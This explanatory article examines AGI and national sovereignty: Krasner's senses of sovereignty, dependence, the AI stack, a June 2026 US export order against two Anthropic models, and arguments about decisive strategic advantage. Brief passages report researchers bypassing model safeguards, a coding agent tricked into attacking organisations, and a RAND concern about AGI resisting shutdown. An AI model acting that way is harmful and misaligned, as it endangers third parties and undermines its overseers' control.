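# Artificial General Intelligence and National Sovereignty

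## What sovereignty, dependence and AGI mean in this debate

The debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI) and national sovereignty is about whether control of the most advanced AI determines how freely other states can govern themselves. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Sovereignty is a state's authority to make and enforce its own decisions without another power having the final say. The two topics became linked because nearly all developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, work in two "producer states", the United States and China, while ministries, banks and hospitals elsewhere now use their products. Concern about this dependence stopped being hypothetical on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from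 the American company Anthropic.

Analysts disagree about what AGI would mean for national sovereignty. Some expect it to give whichever state controls it a decisive advantage. Others want states to build their own advanced AI, or think dependence is unavoidable and look for ways to manage it. Sceptics regard AGI as the wrong measure of national power, and some critics fear AI companies more than any foreign government. These groups often argue about different things, partly because "sovereignty" and "AGI" each have several meanings.

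### Four senses of sovereignty

The American political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four meanings of sovereignty in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001). This is a standard way to divide the concept, and foreign AI bears on each meaning differently.

International legal sovereignty means that states recognize one another as independent territorial entities, competent to sign treaties. AI has little effect on this recognition. A government whose civil servants use an American chatbot still keeps its seat at the United Nations. The one obvious exception is coercion, since Krasner regards legal sovereignty as compatible with any agreement that a state enters voluntarily. A government that gave up its right to tax foreign AI firms under threat of losing their models would not have agreed freely.

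Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority in law and in fact. Krasner's historical examples of breaches include the bondholders' committees that regulated finance in some Balkan states in the nineteenth century, and the conditions that the International Monetary Fund attaches to loans. A foreign licence that restricted which of a country's own agencies could use a model, and for what, would resemble these. An outright refusal to sell is harder to classify as a breach, because the seller claims no authority over the buyer.

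Domestic sovereignty covers both the authority structures inside a state and their ability to regulate what people do. If a tax office screens returns with a foreign AI model and the supplier withdraws it, the office keeps all its legal powers but collects less tax.

Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border. A health ministry may forbid doctors to paste patient records into a model hosted abroad, yet have no practical way to stop them. Krasner treats a loss of interdependence sovereignty as a loss of control rather than authority, and adds that it implies some loss of domestic control too. For example, a state that cannot stop drugs at the border will struggle to stop their use at home.

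A state can have some of these goods without the others. Somalia in the late 1990s could not police its borders, yet kept its Vattelian sovereignty so long as no outsider tried to shape its institutions. The Soviet satellites had full recognition while Moscow penetrated their domestic structures. Members of the European Union used their legal sovereignty to sign away part of their Vattelian sovereignty. Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together", so the claim that foreign AI erodes sovereignty means little unless it is clear which good is meant. He also argues that sovereignty never had a golden age, because every major peace treaty since 1648 violated the model in some way. A country that buys its AI abroad is therefore not losing a sovereignty that was once complete.

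Krasner's distinction between contracts and coercion matters more for AI than the long history does. Rulers accept limits under a contract because they gain by it, whereas in coercion a stronger state threatens to make a weaker one worse off. A country that accepts security inspections in return for access to a model has made a contract. If the supplier's government later threatens to cut off the service unless the country changes a policy, it is using coercion, and the threat has force because the country came to rely on the model under the contract.

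### Autonomy, power and the kind of dependence that hurts

A state can keep all four goods and still lack strategic autonomy, the practical ability to act on its own decisions. *European Strategic Autonomy* (2019), from the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, defines it for foreign and security policy as the ability to set priorities and make decisions, together with the institutional, political and material means to carry them out. A later SWP paper, *Rethinking Strategic Sovereignty*, distinguishes this from mere capacity to act, which may serve someone else's priorities. An air force that can fly only with an ally's targeting software has capacity, but it has autonomy only as long as the ally agrees with the mission.

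Power is the ability to change what others do, and a state may have autonomy without much power. Dependence connects the two, because one side's need can give the other influence. Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, found two meanings of "dependence" in several centuries of usage. In the weaker one, events in one country affect another, as when a foreign recession lowers exports. In the stronger one, a country relies on another for something that would be hard to do without. The two meanings differ in how easily the parties can break the relationship. One of Baldwin's examples is a seventeenth-century reference to "depending upon forraign Countries for Hemps", the fibre used in ships' ropes.

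All trade creates some of the stronger kind of dependence, because people trade to gain and are by definition worse off if they lose those gains. The economist Albert Hirschman, whom Baldwin quotes, concluded that the influence one country acquires over another through trade depends first of all on how much the other gains from it. For AI, this means that the better the foreign model, the more leverage its supplier has, even if neither side intended it.

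Whether trade dependence is ordinary or harmful depends on how much an interruption costs and how quickly the buyer can switch suppliers. The damage is roughly the daily loss multiplied by the number of days until a substitute works, plus the price of switching. Suppose one agency loses €1 million a day but can change supplier in three days. It loses €3 million before switching costs. Another agency loses only €100,000 a day but needs a year to rebuild its systems around a different model, so it loses €36.5 million and is far worse off despite the smaller daily loss.

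Governments have begun to write the switching test into policy. The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), dated five days after the American order, calls for systems that let users change provider and technology "within reasonable time and financial expenditure". The text is not legally binding and gives no figure for "reasonable". A supplier can also exert pressure without cutting anyone off completely. Baldwin's account of dependence covers these lesser changes too, which for AI would include a higher price, a slower service or a weaker model.

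### What counts as AGI

The idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is older than the term. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), the researcher Shane Legg coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. It stayed in technical writing for years, and its meaning has since shifted, as the science journalist George Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

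The definition that opens this section, which emphasises economically useful cognitive work, comes from Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* sorts the rival definitions by the work a system must match. Some people set the threshold at AI research, because a developer whose models improve their successors could gain a growing lead over everyone else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, looks to science in general and speaks of a "country of geniuses in a datacentre". Others set the threshold at ordinary office work, much of which relies on unwritten know-how, because they expect the economic change to come from there. The most demanding definitions include physical labour. OpenAI's definition, a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", arguably includes it,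 while Google DeepMind's framework leaves physical tasks out and grades systems by level.

The definitions differ largely because their authors disagree about where AGI's consequences would come from. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that they also differ because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use working definitions that suit their own roadmaps and accounts of risk. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tries to avoid this problem by borrowing from human testing. It takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores models across ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. Newer models have since overtaken both.

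When Negele and colleagues closed their review in November 2025, AI models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with software tools, alone or in teams. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Their performance is still uneven. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this test in the standard set-up and 99.9% when an adapter preserved its reasoning between requests.

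After that model's release in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither man tied the claim to a definition or a test, and Australian specialists promptly disputed it in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). For a government deciding what to buy, the label matters less than it might seem, because a country can depend dangerously on a model that fails every strict definition of AGI if enough of its hospitals or tax offices run on it.

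### The AI stack

For AI, a government depends on a series of layers, usually called the AI stack. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) starts its list with minerals and treats networks, data and governance as separate layers, but six layers are enough to follow most arguments.

Energy is the bottom layer, because data centres need electricity constantly. The next layer is the specialised chips that supply most of the computing power, or compute, for AI. Often one firm designs them and another manufactures them in a different country. Data centres house thousands of these chips, and cloud companies rent out time on them, so a ministry can use compute that it does not own and that may be abroad. The model comes next. It is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which encode what the system has learnt from data. Applications are the layer people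 see. For example, a tool that sorts hospital referrals passes each request to a model and displays the answer. People are the last layer, though every layer needs them to design, build and repair it.

A chokepoint is a stage with so few providers that one of them, or its government, can cut others off. How quickly a cutoff does harm depends on the stage. If a country can no longer buy new chips, the ones it has keep running, and the harm builds over years as they age and rivals install better ones. If a developer blocks access to a model, every application that relies on it stops the same day. However, losing a model is usually quicker to recover from. A competent team might move an application to another model in days or weeks, while a country would need many years to start making its own advanced chips.

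### What a user loses when a supplier withdraws

Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of data through many chips and adjusting the model's parameters until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks it something. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that a state can seek sovereignty over either stage or both. Controlling training gives it a say in the data, languages and values that go into a model, and controlling inference lets it keep the service going. A country that could never train a frontier model may still be able to run one if it has a copy of its parameters and the necessary chips.

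The developer decides whether a customer can have the file containing a model's parameters. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters private and customers send requests over the internet through an API, a connection between one program and another. If the supplier withdraws the service, customers lose access to the model and to any version they had adapted on the supplier's servers. Their staff then have to rewrite their instructions and retest their systems on a replacement that may behave differently. Customers keep their own records if they stored them elsewhere.

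With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters and anyone with enough compute can run them. A hospital that has the file on its own machines can keep running the model after the supplier leaves, because no one can recall the copy. But it loses later versions, security fixes and technical help, so its copy falls behind at a rate that depends on the pace of the field. Many users instead run an open-weight model on a rented foreign cloud. The cloud provider can shut them out overnight, and although they still have the file, they need to find other chips before they can run it again.

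A country can also lose control gradually, without any withdrawal. Singh and Sengupta warn that a model trained at home may later pick up foreign dependencies through updates, retraining on user feedback and links to outside services. They think India risks building "sovereign inputs", such as public compute, without securing "sovereign outcomes", because it lacks a coordinated way to manage models once they are in use. Both work for the consultancy Accenture, and their argument is conceptual, not based on any measured case of this happening.

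### An elastic term

Governments were claiming "digital sovereignty" long before anyone spoke of sovereign AI, and the older term was already hard to define. Pohle and Thiel (2020) trace its origins in *Digital sovereignty*. In the 1990s many internet enthusiasts expected networks to make territorial states obsolete, a hope John Perry Barlow expressed in his *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. But China developed the first doctrine of sovereignty over the internet, which Russia and others adapted. In democracies the idea gained ground after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013.

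In 2020 Pohle and Thiel distinguished three kinds of claim made in the name of digital sovereignty. Some concerned the state and the security of its infrastructure, including proposals to keep data within the country. Others were economic and called for helping domestic firms compete with American and Chinese rivals, as with the European cloud project Gaia-X. A third kind, prominent in Germany, concerned individuals' ability to use technology knowingly and independently. Pohle and Thiel conclude that digital sovereignty is less a legal concept than a "discursive practice", something people say to press a demand. The term is vague enough to be useful to politicians of any party, who, as *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty* notes, can project their own priorities onto it.

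Official definitions have not narrowed the meaning of sovereignty much. All EU member states adopted a declaration in Berlin in November 2025. According to the Council of the European Union's summary, *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), it covers the independence of individuals and businesses as well as institutions. A critic on the constitutional-law site Verfassungsblog (2025) objected that the signatories had overlooked the legal core of sovereignty, the ultimate authority to impose and enforce law. That is a little harsh, since the *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) mentions "setting and enforcing our own legal framework", but it emphasises freedom to choose one's own solutions, which is closer to autonomy. The Franco-German paper of June 2026 puts "final decision-making authority" back into the definition and extends it to private organisations.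 It also lets strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another, and it leaves out defence and national security, where being cut off might do the most harm.

The term "sovereign AI" inherited all this. Chatham House, the London think tank, defines it as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests, and finds no two national strategies completely alike. Tanner and colleagues describe AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions, which stops well short of self-sufficiency. Definitions this broad can include the United Arab Emirates' plan for an AI-run government on a "sovereign cloud", in partnership with Microsoft, an American company. A stricter meaning is AI capacity that a state can direct, or keep running, without permission from a foreign government or company. Sovereignty in this sense depends on who could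 switch the AI off and how long the state could carry on afterwards, so a domestic data centre and national branding are not enough.

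## The June 2026 order that cut foreign users off from two American models

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could cut off other countries' access to commercial AI models by sending a letter to one American company. Americans also lost access to the two models involved.

The company, Anthropic, had restricted access to its most powerful technology since April, when it gave a model called Mythos to a small group of companies and institutions and warned that the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for wider release. By early June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The aim was to find vulnerabilities in important software before attackers did. InfoQ (2026), a software-news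 site, reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, of which 6,202 were of high or critical severity.

### From release to reversal

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards passed requests about hacking or sensitive biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. In a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment.

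Three days after the release, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company "until further notice" to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export of either model, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction applied to every foreign national in any country, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm whose client sued over the order.

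Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed online.

Talks began almost immediately. On Monday 15 June senior technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, joined them. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stayed in the background to reduce friction.

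A second letter followed on 26 June, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes it. Organisations on a list called Annex A, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again without a licence. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He did not mention Fable 5, which remained unavailable to everyone.

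On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day with a new classifier, a small AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported method of bypassing the safeguards in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

Lutnick's last letter names three commitments Anthropic made in return. It would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is longer and includes giving government testers early access to its most capable models and providing a "significant" amount of compute for government research. Commerce reserved the right to bring the licence back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".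 Spencer Fane points out that the detailed terms are not public.

### What the government feared, and whether it was right

The order was prompted by the government learning that researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had got past Fable 5's safeguards. There is little dispute about this, but the two sides disagree about how much it mattered and what happened next.

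*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the company's account alongside the administration's, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, the flaw made a "cyber weapon" usable, and the administration turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused its request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks also wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the flaw and that Fable would return as soon as possible, which suggests that the government never meant the ban to be permanent.

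On the evening of the order, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities in question were few, minor and already known, and that it had received only verbal evidence. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted.

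If those tests are right, the order kept very little from a foreign intelligence service, at least with respect to the demonstrated flaws. But the government had reason to worry about more than those flaws. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the public, so one small gap in them might have been a sign of larger ones.

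*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an earlier misuse of an Anthropic product. In a campaign disclosed in November 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Lutnick's letter cited a similar danger, that the models would be diverted to military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Even the law firm Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the fear had a factual basis. On this view, finding out how serious the vulnerability was justified a few weeks without a new product.

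What the government knew on 12 June is still unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House. He said the government makes its own assessments of such risks through the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Yet Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre may have seen something more alarming in June, or the decision may have come before the careful testing. Outsiders cannot tell which without the original assessment.

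Another possible explanation was political. Anthropic was already in court with the administration after a dispute over military use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted speculation that the government was singling the company out, since it had not explained why the order did not cover other developers' models. That theory became somewhat less plausible within two weeks, when OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. However, the government had only asked OpenAI to do this, while its order to Anthropic carried criminal penalties.

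### The legal basis

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export-control law, which covers goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An export usually means sending one of these abroad, but the law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule applies to people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, which is how export controls could reach staff in Anthropic's own offices.

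BIS generally makes rules for a whole industry and invites public comment on them. To act quickly, it can send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular export and takes effect immediately. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the committee that the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications.

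Lutnick cited two legal powers for the letter. One is section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires government agencies to jointly identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect American developers, and whether controls would stop the technology from spreading. They must also allow a period for public comment. The commerce secretary then places controls on the identified technologies, and may do so through interim measures "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

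The statute expressly allows control by letter, but only for technology "identified pursuant to" the joint process, and it is not obvious that anyone had put Fable 5 through that process in the three days since its release. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice procedure and, if not, what entitled it to skip it. Kessler's answer in July, that no interagency review was required, explains how the bureau issues letters but not how the model became an identified technology. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

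Lutnick's other authority was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to impose a worldwide requirement on every foreign person, whatever the purpose. Section 4817 also requires the secretary to consider lists of restricted countries and the likely end users. A rule that applies equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian intelligence officer does not obviously do this, although the government could answer that people can easily disguise their location online.

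Both provisions presuppose an export, but Fable 5 was a closed model that customers used over the internet, so nothing left the country in the ordinary sense. BIS had considered arrangements of this sort three times:

- In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered a question about renting out computing power over the internet. It held that the service fell outside the export rules, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It added that the provider need not ask about a customer's nationality.
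- In 2011 the question was about foreign staff who maintain a cloud provider's servers. By the summary in DeButts (2014), BIS replied that their work was not a deemed export of the data that customers kept there, though access to other controlled technology could still count as one.
- In 2014 BIS looked at customers who use a program in the cloud without downloading it. Such a customer sends in data and gets processed data back, and so, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), there is no export of software.

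Companies relied on these opinions for years. Given the first one, Anthropic's inability to sort its users by nationality looks less careless.

The opinions still leave the government some room to impose controls. Under the 2009 opinion, a provider may not knowingly help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons, and under the 2014 opinion, "there may be export of technology" even when no software is transferred. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, bases the best available defence of the order on a similar idea. If a model's answer contains information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks, the answer itself might count as controlled technology.

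He then separates what the government might have been trying to control. The model's weights are the easiest to classify as technology, and the 2025 AI Diffusion rule, since abandoned, briefly covered them. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect some of its employees and none of its customers. The law arguably covers dangerous answers too. It is much harder to argue that it covers all use of the model by any foreigner, including a request to tidy up a spreadsheet. To do so, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so the legal argument depends on the disputed facts about the safeguards.

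Mayer Brown sees another gap in the letter, which does not identify the controlled items that the models would supposedly help anyone develop, produce or use. Congress also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote use of controlled technology, and the bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote the letter. Legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm an existing power, so the bill is evidence against his reading but does not refute it.

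On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued in the federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. Anthropic was not a party. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) explains that some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have affected the company even if Anthropic had been able to keep American users connected. The government lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed, and Legion had dropped the case by the end of July, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether using a model from abroad is an export, so BIS can send the same kind of letter again on the same theory.

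### Who lost access, and how they responded

The immediate damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short a time for a ministry or a hospital to come to rely on it, and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models, such as Opus 4.8, or use another company's. Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", but it complained largely that competitors would gain ground during the suspension, and all of those competitors had lost the same two models.

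Security specialists had more to lose, because they wanted the same abilities that made the models alarming. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was evaluating them when it lost access. Axios reported that the loss of access had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the measure was aimed at attackers but had hurt defenders and angered Europeans. Rozenshtein noted that the order might also lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

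The rules on deemed exports do not apply to American citizens or permanent residents, many of whom were born abroad. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that a ban on foreign nationals shuts most of the leading laboratories' engineers out of their own models, since it bases this on up to 70% of technical staff being foreign-born.

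Customers had little claim to compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. According to Spencer Fane, part of the reason is that service agreements typically give customers credit for a short technical fault and let them cancel after a very long one, and the eighteen-day suspension fell between the two.

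Washington wanted concessions from Anthropic and got them. It asked nothing of other states, so the order was not coercion of them in Krasner's sense, and foreign governments had nothing to offer that would have ended the suspension sooner. Lutnick and Amodei were both due at the G7 summit in Evian, France, that week, and Reuters thought the two Americans might continue negotiating with each other there. This may trouble a country that worries about dependence more than a deliberate threat would, since it could lose a service through a dispute in which it has no part.

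American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 first, under the letter of 26 June. A French engineer employed by one of them could use the model again before Glasswing's partners abroad could. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about when to readmit its international partners, although the end of the licence requirement meant it no longer legally had to.

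Competitors quickly promoted alternatives. The Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who collected these examples, treat the releases as responses to the order. The advertising may have been, but Z.ai and Rio must have had their models nearly ready beforehand, because a large model takes more than a day or two to build. Graylin and Rosenwasser also predict that the loss of trust will be hard to repair, but they published this on the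 day Fable 5 returned, too early to know whether customers would leave.

### The rules on release and foreign access since then

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order meant to deal with dangerous models by agreement. Developers may show the government a powerful new model up to 30 days before release so that officials can examine its cyber abilities. They may also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order gave security agencies 60 days to devise a classified test for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". It states that it creates no mandatory licensing or permit requirement.

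The June 2026 order weakened that promise. When a congressman asked Kessler how he could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The law firm HSF Kramer describes the scheme as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Staged releases have continued. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Even when no export control is in force, a foreign government must therefore be on a list of vetted partners to use the most capable version of a model.

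Anthropic does not object to government control in principle. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the state should be able to block a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His company complained that the June action had no transparent process and no clear standard. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected more broadly that the government was increasingly making major policy in private letters to single companies. The letter that ended the affair contains no criteria for restoring the controls and no right to notice or appeal, and it binds only Anthropic.

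Mayer Brown suggests that BIS instead publish a temporary export category with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models worried the government. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that it did so to comply with the June directive. In June Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so American businesses also lost the models and had their own reasons to press for a quick end to the order. A developer that knows its users' nationalities could obey another such order by cutting off only foreigners.

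## The view that whoever controls AGI decides how sovereign other states are

When the June 2026 order cut off access to Fable 5, its users could switch to other models. Some strategists expect a time when a state that loses access to the best AI will have no comparable alternative. They conclude that whichever government controls AGI will decide how much freedom other governments have, and that any country's AGI policy is therefore also foreign policy. President Trump has expressed a version of this view as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

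Advocates differ over details, but most versions of the argument go through the same steps:

1. AGI multiplies labour and research. At present the number of people available to work limits how fast an economy can grow. A state with AGI could add workers, including scientists, as quickly as it could add chips and electricity.
2. The gains compound. Some of the new researchers would work on AI itself, and their improvements would make the next generation of AI researchers better still.
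3. The lead turns into economic and military strength. Faster growth pays for larger forces, and automated research designs better weapons.
4. The holder can set the terms on which others get access, because they need its AI to keep up.
5. States without AGI therefore keep their legal sovereignty but lose real choice. They still have parliaments and embassies, but they cannot afford to refuse what the holder asks.

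### How the argument developed

The oldest part of the argument is its end point, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that such a lead is relative, because a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. It also requires more than the power to destroy. Several nuclear states could devastate any country on earth, but none can dominate the others, because they would retaliate. In Bostrom's account, the dominant agent could be the AI itself. Later writers usually put a government in that position, which assumes that the government can control its AI.

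In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the idea to recommend American policy in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his online series *Situational Awareness*. Like most writers in this tradition, he was concerned less with AGI than with superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds the most capable people in every domain. He thought AGI mattered because it would do the research that led to superintelligence. He argued that billions of automated scientists and engineers could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

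Aschenbrenner's model was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours, with 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He attributed this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might suffice if AI improved itself fast enough. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Iraq also suffered from poor training, command and morale, and had no allies to help it, as critics cited by Negele and colleagues point out.

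Aschenbrenner also described the deal that the United States would offer China and other adversaries once it was clearly going to win. They would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. He meant this as a generous settlement, and compared it to the offer of peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. But under this deal, every other state would have freedom from outside interference, which Krasner calls Vattelian sovereignty, only because Washington granted it.

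The idea soon reached the American national security establishment in a more cautious form. Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee what RAND, an American research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy, thought the government should prepare for. His testimony, based on a paper with his colleague Joel Predd, gives five problems:

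- Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly produce a decisive capability, such as a first cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot retaliate in kind.
- Systemic shifts: widespread use of AGI might change what wins wars, for example by favouring large numbers of weapons over a few precise ones.
- Empowered nonexperts: AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" to people who want to make a dangerous weapon but do not know how.
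- Artificial entities: an AGI might act on its own, against its makers' intentions, and resist being turned off.
- Instability: states might race or strike first because of what they believe about AGI, even if they are wrong.

This list supports the argument less than it seems to. A pathogen made by an amateur, or an AI that its developers cannot turn off, would endanger the state that built the AGI along with everyone else, so controlling the technology might not bring the security that the race is meant to achieve. Mitre also thinks that the ability to adopt a new military technology has historically mattered more than inventing it first. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd justify RAND's attention to AGI by saying that any other assumption risks leaving the country "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". That is a good reason to plan for AGI, but not evidence that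 AGI would be decisive.

Negele and colleagues make the argument in terms closer to ordinary trade. They describe a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which producers shape other countries' growth by controlling who can use their systems and on what terms. This influence doesn't require conquest, because a state whose factories and laboratories run on foreign AGI has more to lose each year from a dispute with its supplier. Negele and colleagues fear that Europe will have to choose between deep dependence and economic and strategic marginalisation, though they do not regard either explosive growth or a military upheaval as inevitable.

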